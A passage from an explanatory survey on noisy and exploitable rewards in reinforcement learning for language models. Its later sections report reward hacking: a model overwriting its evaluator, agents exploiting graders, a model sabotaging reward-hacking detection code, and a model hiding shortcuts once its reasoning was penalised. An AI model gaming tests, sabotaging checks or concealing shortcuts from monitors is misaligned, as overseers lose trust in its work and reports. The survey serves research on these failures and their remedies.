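Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J is still 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

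### Large gains from random rewards

If J = 0 teaches a model nothing, training on random rewards should be pointless. But Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported large gains from it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the change in its MATH500 score:

| What the reward favoured | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
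| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers labelled as wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 |
| Answers in the requested format | 13.8 |

This resembles the translation experiment in which a constant reward did as well as BLEU. Shao and colleagues found that the useless rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, so the explanation had to be specific to the Qwen model. They pointed to its tendency to reason in code without running it. It did this in 65% of answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even with useless rewards.

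Their explanation of how random rewards could strengthen a habit relies on GRPO's limit on the size of each change in a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 60% can gain 12 percentage points before training stops raising it, while a token at 2% can gain only 0.4. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, so this unequal limit could favor whatever the model already tends to do.

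Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this effect is too small to act as a learning signal. They found that the limit makes a model's output more predictable, but that this alone did not improve its answers. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and proposed that random rewards harm a strong starting model less because it writes few wrong answers for them to reinforce.

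Another explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random or wrong rewards made training unstable, and reversing the correct rewards made it collapse. Random rewards may have helped on MATH500 mainly by helping the model recall solutions it had memorized.

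Memory can't be the whole story, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw gains on synthetic problems. They took two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun learning from more selective, task-focused data. Both learned from exactly the same responses with exactly the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination:

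| Who wrote the responses | Who learned from them | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical training, so the quality of the responses cannot be the only reason, as Chen and colleagues' account would suggest. Something in the later model made it easier to improve. The best and average results also differ widely. In one row, the best run with random rewards rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average run in that row reached only 18%.

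Mao and colleagues then replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. A model can evidently improve without a real question or an informative reward if the prompt elicits a useful way of working and a few lucky updates reinforce it.

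Some of the original gain may also be a measurement artefact, because Chandak and colleagues questioned the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards*, among other papers. The mechanism is still disputed. It is sensible to test a new reward alongside a random one and on several model families. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

### Wrong answers that were right

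The evidence for a gain from wrong labels has a simpler flaw, which is that some of the labels were correct. Shao and colleagues had used answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that did not match the official key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of these answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program failed to recognize that two expressions were equal.

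They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems with keys that really were wrong. A model trained on those keys scored lower than one trained on correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When allowed several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

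The mislabelled answers probably explain only a small part of Shao and colleagues' result. Models trained on their wrong labels scored 5 points lower than models trained on correct ones, and models trained on the cleaned-up wrong labels scored 9 points lower. If the two sets of experiments are comparable, the cleaned-up wrong labels still produce a gain of about 20 points, and the box reward results suggest that most of it comes from learning to present answers properly.

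Zhu and Kang also studied human errors in BIRD, a popular dataset for turning English questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples and had to correct 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original answers than on the corrected ones. Models trained by imitation copy the same kinds of human error, and these errors still lowered scores when they were in the answer key instead of the text.

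### Why a wrong key is worse than a careless marker

Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered one Qwen model's score by only 4 points, whereas wrong answer keys lowered scores by 6 to 12. Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the difference between random flips and wrong answers that follow the model's own errors. Calculating J separately for each question, which neither Rad and colleagues nor Zhu and Kang do, suggests why this difference matters so much.

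A fixed wrong key never accepts the right answer, so a = 0, but it accepts any wrong answer that matches it. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question 50% of the time, the key's wrong answer 20% of the time, and other wrong answers 30% of the time. The key then accepts 0.2/0.5, or 40%, of the wrong answers, so J = −0.4 and training will steadily teach the model the key's mistake.

If a marker gets 20% of its marks wrong at random on a set of ten questions, J is 0.6 on every question. With enough training, the model learns to answer all ten correctly, because the random errors average out over many attempts. If the answer key is instead wrong for two of the ten questions, J is 1 on the other eight and negative on those two. The model ends up right on eight and wrong on two, and more attempts don't correct this because the key makes the same error every time.

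If the model never produces the key's wrong answer, then b is also zero and J = 0. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such keys inactive because they waste attempts without teaching the mistake. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, with some of the keys replaced by strings that the model was unlikely to write. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks still fell from 44.5% with 10% of the keys replaced to 36.1% with half replaced.

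Because all the questions train the same parameters, the effect of a wrong key also depends on the other questions. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on questions with wrong keys at first rises almost as fast as accuracy on the others, then falls behind. Presumably the model learns general methods from the correct keys and applies them to every question, until the wrong keys begin to steer it away from the correct answers.

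They use that early period to repair the keys. Their method tracks the model's most common answer to each question and replaces the key with that answer if it keeps becoming more common and has been the most common one over the course of training. With half the keys inactive, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9%. Across all the error rates they tried, the gain averaged 3.6 points for inactive keys and 3.9 points for keys the model could match.

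The usual correction for random noise does not help here. If a and b are known, it replaces each reward r with (r − b)/J. For the checker with rates of 0.8 and 0.3, an acceptance then counts as 1.4 and a rejection as −0.6. Right answers average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But this assumes that the same two rates apply to every question. Zhu and Kang tried a related correction, using the true error rates, on data with half of the keys wrong. The model did no better than with ordinary GRPO. None of the other four algorithms they tried consistently beat GRPO either.

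### When the key is ordinary text or the model's own opinion

Correct answer keys take a lot of work to produce, so several groups have looked for rewards that don't need them. Two papers from 2025 use ordinary text instead. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, by researchers at Microsoft, the model reasons before predicting the next piece of a document and earns a reward of 1 if its prediction matches. In *RLP*, by researchers at Nvidia, the reward is how much reasoning first raises the log probability of the next token, compared with predicting it without reasoning.

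Both methods turn almost any text into training material for reasoning, but they treat the text as correct. In the 70/30 example, a reward for matching the text is highest when the model always gives the majority answer, whether or not it is right. The log-probability reward is highest on average at q = 0.7, where imitation also ends up, unless the reasoning reveals which writer made the mistake. If a headline adds an unsupported "Thursday", either method would reward a model for guessing Thursday. These rewards should therefore improve reasoning about text without removing the text's errors.

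Another option is to treat the model's most common answer as the key. Shao and colleagues' 27.1-point gain shows that this can work, at least for a while. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that accuracy first rose and then dropped rapidly, and traced the drop to a loop in which a wrong majority answer is rewarded, becomes more common and is then rewarded more. Masking questions whose majority answer was wrong kept training stable. In a similar run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising.

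A popular misconception would be especially hard to remove this way, because it is likely to be the majority answer from the start. Yang and colleagues' repair method would have the same problem, because an answer can be consistent and increasingly common without being true.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

A wrong answer key stays the same whatever the model does. But some checkers have flaws that a model can exploit on any question, and reward training is very good at finding them. The one-token answers in the entailment experiment and the garbled summaries from over-optimised reward models both resulted from exploiting such flaws.

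Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such flaws in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding them to an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version of the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another also accepted any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the clean checker.

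The results differ because each word usually leads to a different kind of answer. A model that writes "Certainly" tends to solve the problem normally. Its accuracy improves until nearly every answer contains the word and earns a reward, which leaves it nothing more to learn from. A model that writes "python" tends to write a program and then invent the output, because it cannot run code. Rewarding "python" therefore replaced careful arithmetic with made-up numbers.

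Measuring J before training would not have revealed the danger. Suppose that 1% of wrong answers contain the trigger word when training begins and the checker makes no other mistakes. Then a = 1, b = 0.01 and J = 0.99, which looks nearly perfect. Once the model puts the word in every answer, a and b are both 1 and J = 0. If the checker's errors are random, a and b do not change as the model learns.

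The number of mistakes a checker can make is a poor predictor of how much it harms training. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one, the model's accuracy levelled off early. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers but the model did worse, probably because it learned to aim too high or too low.

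Wrongly rejecting answers did much less damage. When one checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

Using a perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay, but overcoming the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would think the problem had gone away.

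### Passing tests without solving the task

These flaws are a practical problem for coding models because a finite set of tests cannot check everything a program might do. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark built from real software bugs. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of sampled tasks from this benchmark, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. In another study, 13 leading models worked as agents on tasks graded by a script, and the share of cases in which they exploited flaws in the grading ranged from 0% to 22.3% across models.

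The risk is greater if the model can change the tests. In one experiment, the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its early attempts to cheat failed, and for a while it went back to trying to solve the problems. A check at that stage would have been falsely reassuring, because by the end of training the model was cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and legitimately solving 1.2% of the problems.

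Imitation can make such cheating easier for a model to discover. In another experiment, six models first learned to copy worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them began to cheat within 100 steps of RL, and their real performance then collapsed. Of eight models trained without the copied solutions, two also learned to cheat, but their real performance levelled off. RL may amplify a rare fault in the imitation data even if the fault does little harm by itself.

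Incomplete tests do not always lead a model to cheat. When researchers trained a model on MBPP, a set of short programming problems with incomplete tests, its training reward was 8 points too high, but its accuracy on new problems hardly changed. Undeserved rewards did not become more common over 800 training steps. The model had apparently found no trick that worked across problems.

Gupta and Joshi also collect the measured effects of several countermeasures:

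| Countermeasure | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the grading scripts for agents | Share of attempts that exploit the grader | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Train a judge model to reject known tricks | Average number of wrong acceptances during training | 655 | 42 |
| Reduce the advantage of attempts with internal signs of cheating | Share of attempts that cheat | 99.9% | 24.9% |
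| Suppress those internal signs when the model writes | Share of attempts that cheat | 99.9% | 72.3% |

Repairing the grader seems to be the best option, because the agents solved as many tasks as before. In a separate project, an automatic procedure repaired nine of eleven exploitable programming tasks for $3.60 in total. The retrained judge prevented every collapse in its experiment, but when researchers searched for new tricks, it still accepted 9% to 31% of the wrong answers that used them.

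The last two rows come from the experiment with Phi-4-mini. The researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and gave less credit to attempts where that pattern was strong. Intervening during training worked far better than intervening afterwards, but the model still solved only 12.0% of the problems. Each of these methods has been tested on only one task or a few models, so none is a general solution yet.

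### Effects beyond the cheating itself

Cheating on tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on programming tasks from the company's real training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed.

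As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. The setup made cheating easier to discover than usual, so these rates are weak evidence of how often this happens by accident.

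The most effective remedy was to add a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think that a model which cheats against its instructions learns that it is the sort of model that does bad things, whereas a model with permission learns only to cheat on these tests. Because the method doesn't stop the model from writing bad programs, developers still need to fix the tests.

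A more obvious remedy is to read the model's reasoning and penalise it for planning a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which on its own would have suggested that the penalty was working. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

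Reasoning can be uninformative even when training does not reward or penalize it directly. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the results. They then cut its reasoning short at several points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning affected the answer less after training than before. On 18, it hardly affected the answer after training, so the model had in effect chosen its answer before it began to reason.

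An added reward reversed this without lowering accuracy. It directly rewarded reasoning that affected the answer and from which another model could recover the answer. Imitating a small number of good worked solutions before RL also helped. But neither remedy tested whether the model was honest about shortcuts. A model could still earn the added reward by reasoning clearly towards an answer that exploits a faulty test.
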